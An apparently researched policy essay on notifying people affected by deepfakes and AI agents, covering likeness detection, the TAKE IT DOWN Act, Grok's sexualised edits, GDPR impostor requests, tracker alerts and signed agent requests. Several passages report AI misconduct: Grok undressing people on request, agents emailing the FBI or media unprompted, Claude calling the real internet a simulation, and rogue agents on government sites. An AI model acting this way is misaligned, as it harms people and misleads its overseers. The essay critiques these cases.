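Creators flagged relatively few videos for removal in the first year, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). They may have found most of the videos harmless, or doubted that a request would succeed. If most were harmless, letting people choose which videos to flag is better than deleting every match.

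To find fakes of enrolled creators, YouTube has to scan many people who never agreed to it. It says it scans every face in a new video, including children's, and immediately discards the data for faces that don't match an enrolled creator. It relies on creators' consent for their own data and on its "legitimate interests" for everyone else's. This seems reasonable if it really does discard the data, since a brief scan harms a bystander much less than a fake can harm its victim. But the same scan could find anyone whose face template is added to the system, so the protection depends on strict control over enrolment. The ID check is as important as the matching, because without it a stalker could enrol a victim's face and receive a list of new videos of them.

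#### Sora's characters

Sora, OpenAI's video app, could notify people when they were depicted, without searching videos for their faces. Users created a "cameo", later renamed a "character", by recording themselves following a series of instructions, which made it harder to enrol someone else. They also decided who could use it. When a friend chose that character for a video, the choice identified the person being depicted. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported at the launch that the person received a notification and could approve the use or delete the video.

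People soon found that permission to use their face gave others a lot of freedom. 9to5Mac described friends making videos of a person expressing the opposite of that person's political views. OpenAI then let people set restrictions, such as a ban on political commentary. A restriction that stops the app from making a humiliating video is more useful than a notice about it, because deleting the video after a friend has watched it doesn't undo much of the harm.

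Sora later let users make videos from photographs of family and friends. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the user only had to confirm that the people in the photo had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos, but its account doesn't mention notifying the people shown. People with a Sora character could see even unpublished drafts that used it, while people in an uploaded photo had to rely on the uploader to be honest about their consent.

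OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026. Its design is still worth copying wherever users pick a real person from a list of people who have agreed to be depicted, because the notice requires no face scanning and can arrive before anyone publishes the video.

### Who should have a template?

Enrolment should be voluntary. An actor or newsreader who faces a steady stream of fakes may gladly give a company a template of their face in return for alerts, and can have it deleted later. But someone who has spent years keeping their picture off the internet would not want a company to hold such a template, even to protect them.

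The arithmetic also favours people whom others often fake. Suppose that a platform receives 20 million new faces a day, and that its software wrongly matches a given template with one face in a billion. Each enrolled person would then receive:

20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.02 false alerts a day

This is one false alert per person every 50 days. An actor who appears in a new fake every week would hardly notice. A landlord who appears in one fake in ten years would get about 73 false alerts in that time, and might have stopped opening them before the real one arrived. If a billion people enrolled, the platform would send 20 million false alerts a day, each pointing someone to a picture of a stranger. A filter for AI-altered pictures, such as YouTube's, would reduce the false alerts but also miss some fakes.

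The main weakness of voluntary enrolment is that most victims won't have enrolled. Few people expect a neighbour or colleague to make a fake video of them, and those who do would have to enrol separately on every platform that offered alerts. Schoolchildren can't use YouTube's system because of its age limit, although classmates have used AI to make sexual images of some of them. If 10,000 people appear in abusive videos and 2% have enrolled, the system could alert at most 200 of them, even with perfect matching.

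### Removal on request

The United States relies on victims to report sexual images. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the person's consent, including AI images that a reasonable viewer couldn't distinguish from real ones. If the Act's other conditions are met, publishing such an image can lead to up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a child.

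Since 19 May 2026, the Act has required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a signed request from the victim or someone acting for them. The request includes contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement that the victim did not consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about, and it can face a penalty of $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) suggests giving each request a report number, similar to an action identifier, so that victims can follow its progress.

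Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies the day after the duties took effect. The law firm also recommends accepting requests from people without an account, which is essential for non-users. Some websites exist to publish such images and would probably ignore a request. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department seized the web addresses of several of these sites.

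#### How do victims find out?

The Act's 48-hour period starts when the victim makes a request, which could be months after the image first appears. The FTC's advice to victims, reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), also starts from when "you discover" that someone has shared an image.

Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose case helped persuade Congress to pass the Act, found out from friends in 2023 that a classmate had made and shared fake nude pictures of her. Her family spent about nine months trying to get them off Snapchat, and succeeded after a senator's office intervened. The Act should cut a delay like that to two days, but it would not help a girl if nobody told her about the pictures.

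Other victims find out from the person who made the image, sometimes as part of a threat, or come across it by searching for their own name. Little good evidence shows how common each route is or how many victims never find out. The Act also requires platforms to remove images only if they have been published, so a victim can't use it against a picture that a colleague keeps on his phone.

Once someone has found an image, platforms can look for copies without using facial recognition. Software turns the picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of other pictures. Some kinds of hash still match after someone has cropped or slightly altered the picture. StopNCII, a free service, lets adults create a hash on their own device and shares it with participating platforms, so the image never leaves the device. But the victim needs a copy of the picture, so the service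 can't find a fake they have never seen.

Platforms could tell some victims earlier without building face templates. People who post sexual fakes to humiliate someone often include the victim's name or tag their account. If a platform removes such a post under its own rules, it could tell the tagged person that it has removed a post about them and offer more information. This would miss pictures with no name attached, but it would help some of the people the poster had made easiest to find.

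### The Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. They often asked in public replies to women's own posts, and Grok posted the edited pictures in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not measure how many of the three million showed real people who had not consented.

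Many of the women shown in these pictures probably found out quickly, because X usually notifies people of replies to their posts. Reuters reported that a musician in Rio de Janeiro saw notifications that users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but it didn't. When she protested publicly, other users asked for even more explicit pictures of her. Prompt, specific notice was of little use to her because the company that ran Grok had not yet stopped it from making such pictures.

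X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to the American clearing house for such reports. *csam*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn on the news site Techdirt, describes these arrests and the lawsuits against xAI, which makes Grok. In July, xAI itself sued a user over such images. The arrests show that reports to the authorities can lead to action against offenders even when the victim does nothing.

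To notify someone about each image, X would have had to send about 270,000 notices a day:

3,000,000 ÷ 11 ≈ 273,000

Notifying people would also have required identifying the people in each picture. Refusing to undress anyone would have been far simpler, because it doesn't require knowing who they are. Refusing would also have protected people who don't use X, including children whose parents had posted their pictures.

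The Take It Down Act's removal rules were not yet in force when this happened, and they would still not cover many similar images. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier law that covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini probably doesn't qualify. Minnesota tried to go further by banning "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block the law. Masnick, in *nudify*, agrees that the law is overbroad and probably unconstitutional, although he thinks people should shun those who use such software. A narrower rule against sexualised edits of identifiable people without their consent would be easier to defend than a ban on the tools.

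### When notice causes harm

Being told about an image can also hurt the person it shows. In the United States, crime victims have a right to be notified of court proceedings that concern them, so people whose childhood abuse was recorded can receive a new notice each time prosecutors charge someone with possessing the images. Some have received hundreds of notices, well into adulthood, and each is a reminder that strangers are still looking at the images.

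Victims can decline these notices, and a parent or guardian can decide for a young child. The choice is hard because victims also learn from the notices about cases in which they could claim compensation. A lawyer can receive the notices instead, so that the victim can still claim compensation without the distress of reading them.

Someone depicted in a sexual fake should have a similar choice. The platform should first tell them only that it has found something about them, that the message does not include the image, and where they can get support. The person could then ask for details, name a friend or lawyer to receive them, or decline and change their mind later. YouTube already allows part of this by letting a channel's managers and editors review matches and report them on the enrolled person's behalf.

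Declining notices should not leave the image online. A platform that finds an obviously sexual fake of an enrolled person should be able to remove it, keep a copy securely for the police and send no further notices unless asked. At present, an enrolled creator generally has to look through the matches before the platform will act on them, which could distress someone whose matches are mostly sexual.

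### Satire, art and reporting

Satirists should not have to notify the people they mock. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, partly because public debate would suffer if public figures could win damages for hurt feelings. If the magazine had needed to send Falwell the parody first, his lawyers could have pressured it before publication. A student with a small channel would give in to such pressure sooner than a magazine with its own lawyers.

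A politician shown riding a giant chicken in an AI video has no facts to correct. A false accusation against a named private person is different, because that person may have evidence that it is wrong but no audience for their reply. Journalists need to be able to show part of a fake political speech when they report that it is fake, without first asking the politician it depicts.

Removal systems can create the same pressure after publication. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an intimate image up but has legal protection if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, so a cautious platform will remove doubtful cases. The Act's criminal offence excludes matters of public concern, but its removal rules do not. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, makes the related criticism that the removal system may cover more content than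 the crime does.

This risk seems acceptable for sexual images, since few satirists need a realistic fake nude to make their point, but it would be much harder to accept for every use of someone's face. The proposed NO FAKES Act, which YouTube supports, would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's face and voice. Techlicious reports that organisations including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue the bill would weaken protection for satire and parody.

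Alerting powerful people can also intimidate those who depict them, even if no videos are removed. In March 2026 YouTube opened likeness detection to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists, without disclosing their names or countries. The tool can alert a candidate to a fake resignation speech on the eve of an election. It can also give a minister a list of new videos that mock them, with a filter for channel size. In a country where mocking a minister can lead to arrest, that list could endanger the people who made the videos, even if YouTube refused every request to remove them.

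YouTube could reduce this danger by sending officials only videos that viewers might mistake for real ones, not obvious satire. Its reviewers already consider realism and satire when someone requests a removal, so they could apply similar tests before an official sees the match. The reviewers would miss some deceptive videos, but officials usually have staff who watch for them, and can easily get the public's attention to deny them.

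## How can a notice reach the right person without creating new risks?

An operator should send a notice about an AI agent through a channel that already reaches the person affected, such as the email thread the agent started or the person's account on the platform where it acted. If the operator has to identify the person first, it may collect more data than the agent did. Recipients also need a way to check that a notice is genuine, because criminals impersonate both people requesting data and companies sending warnings.

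### Finding a stranger in order to tell them

Suppose a relocation company's AI agent researches a landlord and reads a review signed "Dan, Flat 3" that complains about the landlord's temper. The company knows nothing else about Dan, so to notify him it would have to search old tenancy records for his surname and address. It would then have a file linking a named former tenant to a complaint he made without giving his surname. If it notified the wrong Dan, it would also reveal the complaint to a stranger.

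Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that doesn't need to know who someone is for its own purposes doesn't have to collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. The relocation company therefore doesn't have to look for Dan, but it can't use Article 11 to avoid telling the landlord, because it set out to research the landlord by name.

Dan can still contact the company and supply details that link him to the review, but proving a link like this can be intrusive. The researchers behind *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018) asked online tracking companies for their own data. In one round of requests, they had to sign four affidavits and send six copies of government identity cards. A tracking company often recognises a browser by a code stored in it, without knowing whose browser it is. Anyone who sends an identity card to find out what the company has recorded gives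 it the name and face it was missing. (Alerts about fake videos have a similar drawback, since they require a template of the person's face.)

The extra data may not prove anything. Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies*, point out that an organisation can't check a national identity number it didn't already have on record.

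### Impostors who ask for someone else's data

Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, tested how easily an impostor could misuse an access request by sending requests in Knerr's name to about 150 organisations. Around a quarter of those that held data about her sent sensitive information without checking who was asking. About two-thirds of the organisations that replied revealed whether she had used their services. These included dating services, where having an account can itself be a secret.

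In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues, 2019), 15 of 55 organisations gave an impostor someone's personal data, including financial transactions and location history. Some replies also contained data about other people with the same or a similar name. A landlord who asked what an AI agent had found about them might receive a namesake's private records. *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) reports a lower rate, with 8.9% of organisations disclosing data to anyone who asked. The studies used different organisations and different tricks, so their rates are not directly comparable.

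An impostor can also combine small leaks. *From Shield to Sword* describes a team that sent 718 fraudulent requests about three volunteers, starting with little more than their names and workplaces. The team obtained home addresses, bank account details and a national identity card. A date of birth from one reply made the next request more convincing. One volunteer was very careful about privacy, but the team got about as much data on that person as on the other two.

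Researchers did this work between 2018 and 2021, so it doesn't show how often organisations make these mistakes now. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board advised organisations not to ask for copies of identity documents unless necessary. But better guidance may not be enough. Di Martino and colleagues tested the organisations from the 2019 study again two years after warning them about the problem. Eight of the 15 that had leaked data did so again, and nine others now leaked it too. One organisation asked the impostor to log in, but when the impostor withdrew the request instead, the organisation offered to send the data anyway.

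In the 2019 study, none of the 14 organisations that took requests only through an online account leaked anything. But a non-user has no account with the company behind the agent, and making the landlord open one would mean collecting more data.

The best substitute is proof that the person controls whatever the agent acted on. If the agent emailed the landlord, the company should send its answer only to that address. Someone who writes from a new address claiming to be the landlord would then get nothing. This works less well within a household, since an estranged husband may know his wife's password or answer her phone. Di Martino and colleagues mention a case where the impostor and the victim were divorcing.

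*Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) considers an even more capable impostor, a government that wants a dissident's data. The government can issue itself a genuine identity card in the dissident's name, so a stricter document check wouldn't stop it, but sending the response to the access request only to the address already on file might.

### Fake warnings

Criminals also send fake notices. In 2015, soon after the American health insurer Anthem disclosed a breach, scammers sent emails in its name offering free credit monitoring. In 2017, Equifax set up a separate website for victims of its breach, and a software developer built a copy to show how easily a criminal could imitate it. Equifax staff then mistakenly directed people to the copy on Twitter.

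Warnings about AI agents could work equally well as phishing bait. *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) reproduces much of the email OpenAI sent to Services Australia. The email describes a flaw in a server, offers supporting evidence and is signed by OpenAI's security team. A criminal could copy the text, change the agency's name and attach malicious software labelled as evidence. The recipient could not dismiss the email as absurd, because OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations.

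Recipients are slower to act on real warnings that look like this. Information Age reports that Services Australia staff took five days to confirm the flaw described in OpenAI's email. They would have needed technical checks anyway, but they might have given the email higher priority if they could have quickly confirmed who sent it. OpenAI could, for example, publish a page where recipients enter a notice's identifier to confirm that OpenAI sent it.

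A notice should also make clear how serious the matter is, so that the administrator who receives it doesn't have to guess. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), OpenAI says that a notice doesn't necessarily mean there was a security incident, because it may concern a design issue or a weakness the organisation wants to fix.

### Genuine notices that reveal secrets

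American health insurers often send a summary of each treatment to whoever holds the policy. A father may learn from this summary that his adult daughter visited a sexual health clinic. Even an accurate notice sent to the correct address can therefore reach the wrong person. US law lets patients ask an insurer to write to another address if using the usual one would put them in danger, but they must ask before the letter goes out.

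AI agents could cause the same problem by explaining too much. Suppose someone's agent moves a work meeting because of an appointment at a fertility clinic and gives that reason in its message to a colleague. The colleague only needs to know the new time. A notice should also keep sensitive details out of its subject line and phone preview, which other people may see. The recipient can get those details after logging in or replying.

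### How phones warn people about hidden trackers

Stalkers sometimes hide Bluetooth tags, made for finding keys and luggage, in someone's bag or car. Phones can now warn that person without any company having to identify them.

A tag such as Apple's AirTag broadcasts an identifier with a range of up to 100 metres, according to *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023). Passing phones in the manufacturer's network report where they detected it, and the owner sees the location in an app. The system that warns people they are being tracked uses the same broadcast, which indicates when a tag is away from its owner. If a victim's phone keeps detecting the same tag as the victim travels from work to a shop and then home, the phone shows an alert. The victim can then see where the tag travelled with them, make it play a sound and read how to disable it.

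The phone makes the comparison itself, so Apple doesn't need a list of possible stalking victims. The tag's owner also stays anonymous at first. Someone who finds an AirTag can read its serial number and the last four digits of the owner's phone number by holding a phone to it. Apple can give the owner's account details to the police in response to a valid legal request.

Each manufacturer originally warned people only about its own tags, so a stalker could use an AirTag to follow someone who had a Samsung phone. Apple and Google proposed a common standard in May 2023 and a year later introduced alerts that worked on both iPhones and Android phones.

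The standard has to protect tag owners too. If a tag always broadcast the same identifier, anyone with a Bluetooth receiver could follow its owner. If it changed the identifier every few minutes, a single tag would appear to the victim's phone as many different tags. Under the standard, a tag changes its identifier about every 15 minutes when it is near its owner, but only once a day when they are apart.

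#### Missed tags and false alarms

*AirCatch* (2026) tested phone alerts about trackers and found that they still miss some devices. Apple's phones detected AirTags and tags on Google's network. Google's phones detected original AirTags but missed tags that other companies make for Apple's network. Neither detected trackers from Samsung or Tile. Custom tags that changed identifiers quickly and broadcast less often were especially hard to detect, and some triggered no alert.

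A phone can detect that a tag is travelling with someone, but not why. It may warn a woman who has borrowed her brother's keys, or a commuter who sits near the same tagged bag every morning. Most people can dismiss such a warning quickly. An alert does more harm when it reveals to a thief that a stolen bicycle has a tag on it. In 2023 Tile introduced a mode that hides tags from its own scanning tool, but to use it, owners must give up their anonymity by registering with a government identity document.

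Some evidence suggests that people want these alerts. *AirGuard* (2022) describes a free Android app that detected more trackers than Apple's system in several scenarios. The app had 120,000 active users, and data from more than 30,000 of them showed that it produced alerts in everyday use. Several users confirmed that they had found a tracker. These figures don't show how many alerts involved stalking, or how often an alert stopped it.

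#### Could the same design work for AI agents?

A standard label on agents' emails could help people deal with unwanted contact. A mail program could count the labeled emails on the recipient's own computer, without a central list of recipients. Someone who received 40 emails from agents on one platform could then block all of those agents at once.

The design wouldn't reveal when an agent researches someone. A tracking tag has to broadcast near its victim, but an agent can read about a landlord without sending anything to the landlord's phone. A hostile operator could also leave out the label, much as a determined stalker can build a tag that avoids detection.

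### Who should send the notice?

| Sender | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It can include the notice in the message or change itself | It may misdescribe its own mistake |
| The operator | It knows why it used the agent | It may prefer to keep quiet, or be a private person who wants to stay anonymous |
| The developer | Its logs may show that the same fault affected many people | It often doesn't know who those people are |
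| The platform where the agent acted | It can already reach the people affected | It may not know who gave the agent its instructions |

An agent can handle routine notices, such as identifying itself in an email, but it shouldn't be the only source of information about its own serious errors. During Anthropic's tests, Claude described the real internet as a simulation. If it had written to the companies whose systems it entered, it might have told them they were part of an exercise.

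When an agent acts on a platform, the platform should usually deliver the notice, as GitHub did for the UK AI Security Institute. It can pass on the operator's message without giving the operator anyone's address. It can also combine several notices into one, which would reduce notification fatigue. The operator should still be responsible for what the notice says and for making sure someone sends it, since a platform may not realise that a change was a mistake.

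The developer should give notice when the operator can't or won't. This may involve two companies, because the one that sells an agent often builds it on another company's model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent provider's most basic compliance task is to list the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider could use that list to choose a notice channel for each tool in advance. For a shared calendar, the channel would be the calendar's own messages, and for a public website, it might be the site's published security contact.

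Developers also need contacts for organisations their agents were never supposed to reach. In its apology to Australia, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. A shared list of round-the-clock phone numbers would be an inexpensive first step.

### Agents that decide for themselves whom to tell

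In September 2026 a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) covered the claim on 20 September. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported that a post sharing screenshots of the conversation had more than 8.2 million views and that no independent evidence confirmed that ChatGPT had sent the email. The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT describing what it had done, but a chatbot can be wrong about its own actions, and people can fake screenshots.

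In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in artificial test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the media or law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing by its users. It did this when it had the necessary tools and instructions to act boldly.

The best argument for letting agents report suspected crimes is that an agent may be the only witness to a serious one. But the agent may also lack context. A novelist's notes can look like a murder plan, and a fraud investigator's emails can look like evidence that the investigator committed fraud. Someone could also try to frame a user by emailing them fabricated evidence for their agent to find and report. If the agent then writes from the user's own account, the police may think the user is confessing or making the accusation, and a promise not to send more emails won't undo the one already sent.

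An agent that suspects a serious crime should stop helping and, where the developer's policy provides for it, pass the matter to human reviewers. *OpenAI alertó al FBI tras detectar un posible intento de asesinato* (Luis A., 2026) reports a Florida case in which OpenAI itself alerted the FBI to threats in a user's conversations. A company can also make mistakes, but it can recheck the evidence before contacting the police and answer for the decision afterwards.

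This caution doesn't apply to ordinary notices. When an agent changes a shared booking, the calendar can notify everyone involved under a fixed rule, without the agent having to judge anyone's conduct.

### Proving which agent acted

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent identifier" for information that indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one it is. It works somewhat like a car's number plate, while an action identifier is more like a receipt number because it identifies a single action. The landlord needs the action identifier to dispute one calendar change, and the calendar's owner needs the agent identifier to block an agent that keeps making mistakes.

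Most software sends websites a line of text with its name, but anyone can copy that text. A scraper can use a trusted agent's name to get past a website's defences. Someone could also damage a website under a rival company's name, and the website's owner might then send a complaint or a lawyer's letter to the wrong company.

Signed web requests make this kind of spoofing much harder. The company behind an agent creates two linked digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. When the agent requests a page, the company's software signs the request with the secret key, and the receiving website checks the signature with the published key. If the signature also covers the address and an expiry time, a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere or much later. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent this way in 2025.

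A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved the request, but not that the request was harmless or that the user had a right to make it. Someone could also steal the key, so the company should keep it in separate software that the agent cannot read. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may create other agents to do part of its work, so those agents' requests need to be traceable to the same company.

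A missing signature proves very little. ABC News reports that the AI research lab Transluce found rogue agent activity on government websites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Signatures might have shown whether that activity came from OpenAI if the agents were using their normal connection. An agent that had escaped its test environment, or was using someone else's login, would probably have left no signature.

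A website can check a signature automatically, but a landlord reading an email can't be expected to. Mail providers already check signatures that link an email to the sender's domain, and they could display the company behind a verified agent next to the agent's name. People would still have to watch for names that differ from a real company's by one letter.

### A minimal notice for a changed booking

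In the original example, the renter's agent moved a viewing from Tuesday to Thursday, when another applicant had already booked. Suppose that a letting site runs the calendar. The other applicant has never dealt with the renter, so the site could send them this notice:

| Part of the notice | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | K7QX-94MB |
| Act | An AI agent booked a viewing at the same time as yours |
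| Date | Monday 4 May, 14:10 |
| Responsible organisation | The company that provides the agent, with its contact details |
| How to verify it | Log in to the letting site as usual and find this identifier under "Changes" |
| How to correct it | Choose "Keep my time", or ask for a person to review the change |

The site already has the applicant's contact details from the original booking, so nobody has to collect anything new. The agent's provider doesn't receive those details, and the applicant doesn't learn the renter's name. The notice contains no link, so someone who imitates it can't easily send the applicant to a fake login page.

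If the applicant chooses "Keep my time", the site restores the old booking and tells the renter's agent to find another slot. Better still, the site could have refused the change because someone had already booked Thursday. Shi and DiFranzo recommend putting checks before actions that affect people other than the user, because a check afterwards comes too late. The site should use these checks only for real conflicts, so that people don't start approving them out of habit.

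The renter should remain anonymous unless a dispute can't be settled without their name. Suppose the applicant took a day of unpaid leave and missed the viewing because of the change. They could give the identifier to the agent's provider, which would ask the renter what happened and might offer compensation itself. If the applicant wanted to claim against the renter personally, the provider could disclose the name to a court or an independent complaints body. Police can already get the name of an AirTag's owner in a similar way.

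The site's staff could use the same identifier to see the calendar before and after the change, and an investigator could use it to find the renter's instructions and the permissions the agent used. But Shi and DiFranzo point out that one missing connection can break the path from an action to its correction. For example, a reference number doesn't help the applicant if the person who answers the complaint cannot change the booking.

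The identifier should be random, because an applicant could guess other people's identifiers if they were sequential. It also shouldn't work as a password, since people will put it in emails and screenshots.

Recipients also need to recognise an agent that bothers them repeatedly, without being able to track its user across other recipients. If every notice carried the same permanent code for a renter's agent, ten landlords could compare their notices and reconstruct the renter's search for a flat. If the code changed every time, a landlord couldn't tell whether one agent or four had made four changes to a booking. The provider could solve this by giving the agent a different lasting code for each recipient. Each landlord could then block the agent, but landlords couldn't use their codes to link their notices to the same renter.
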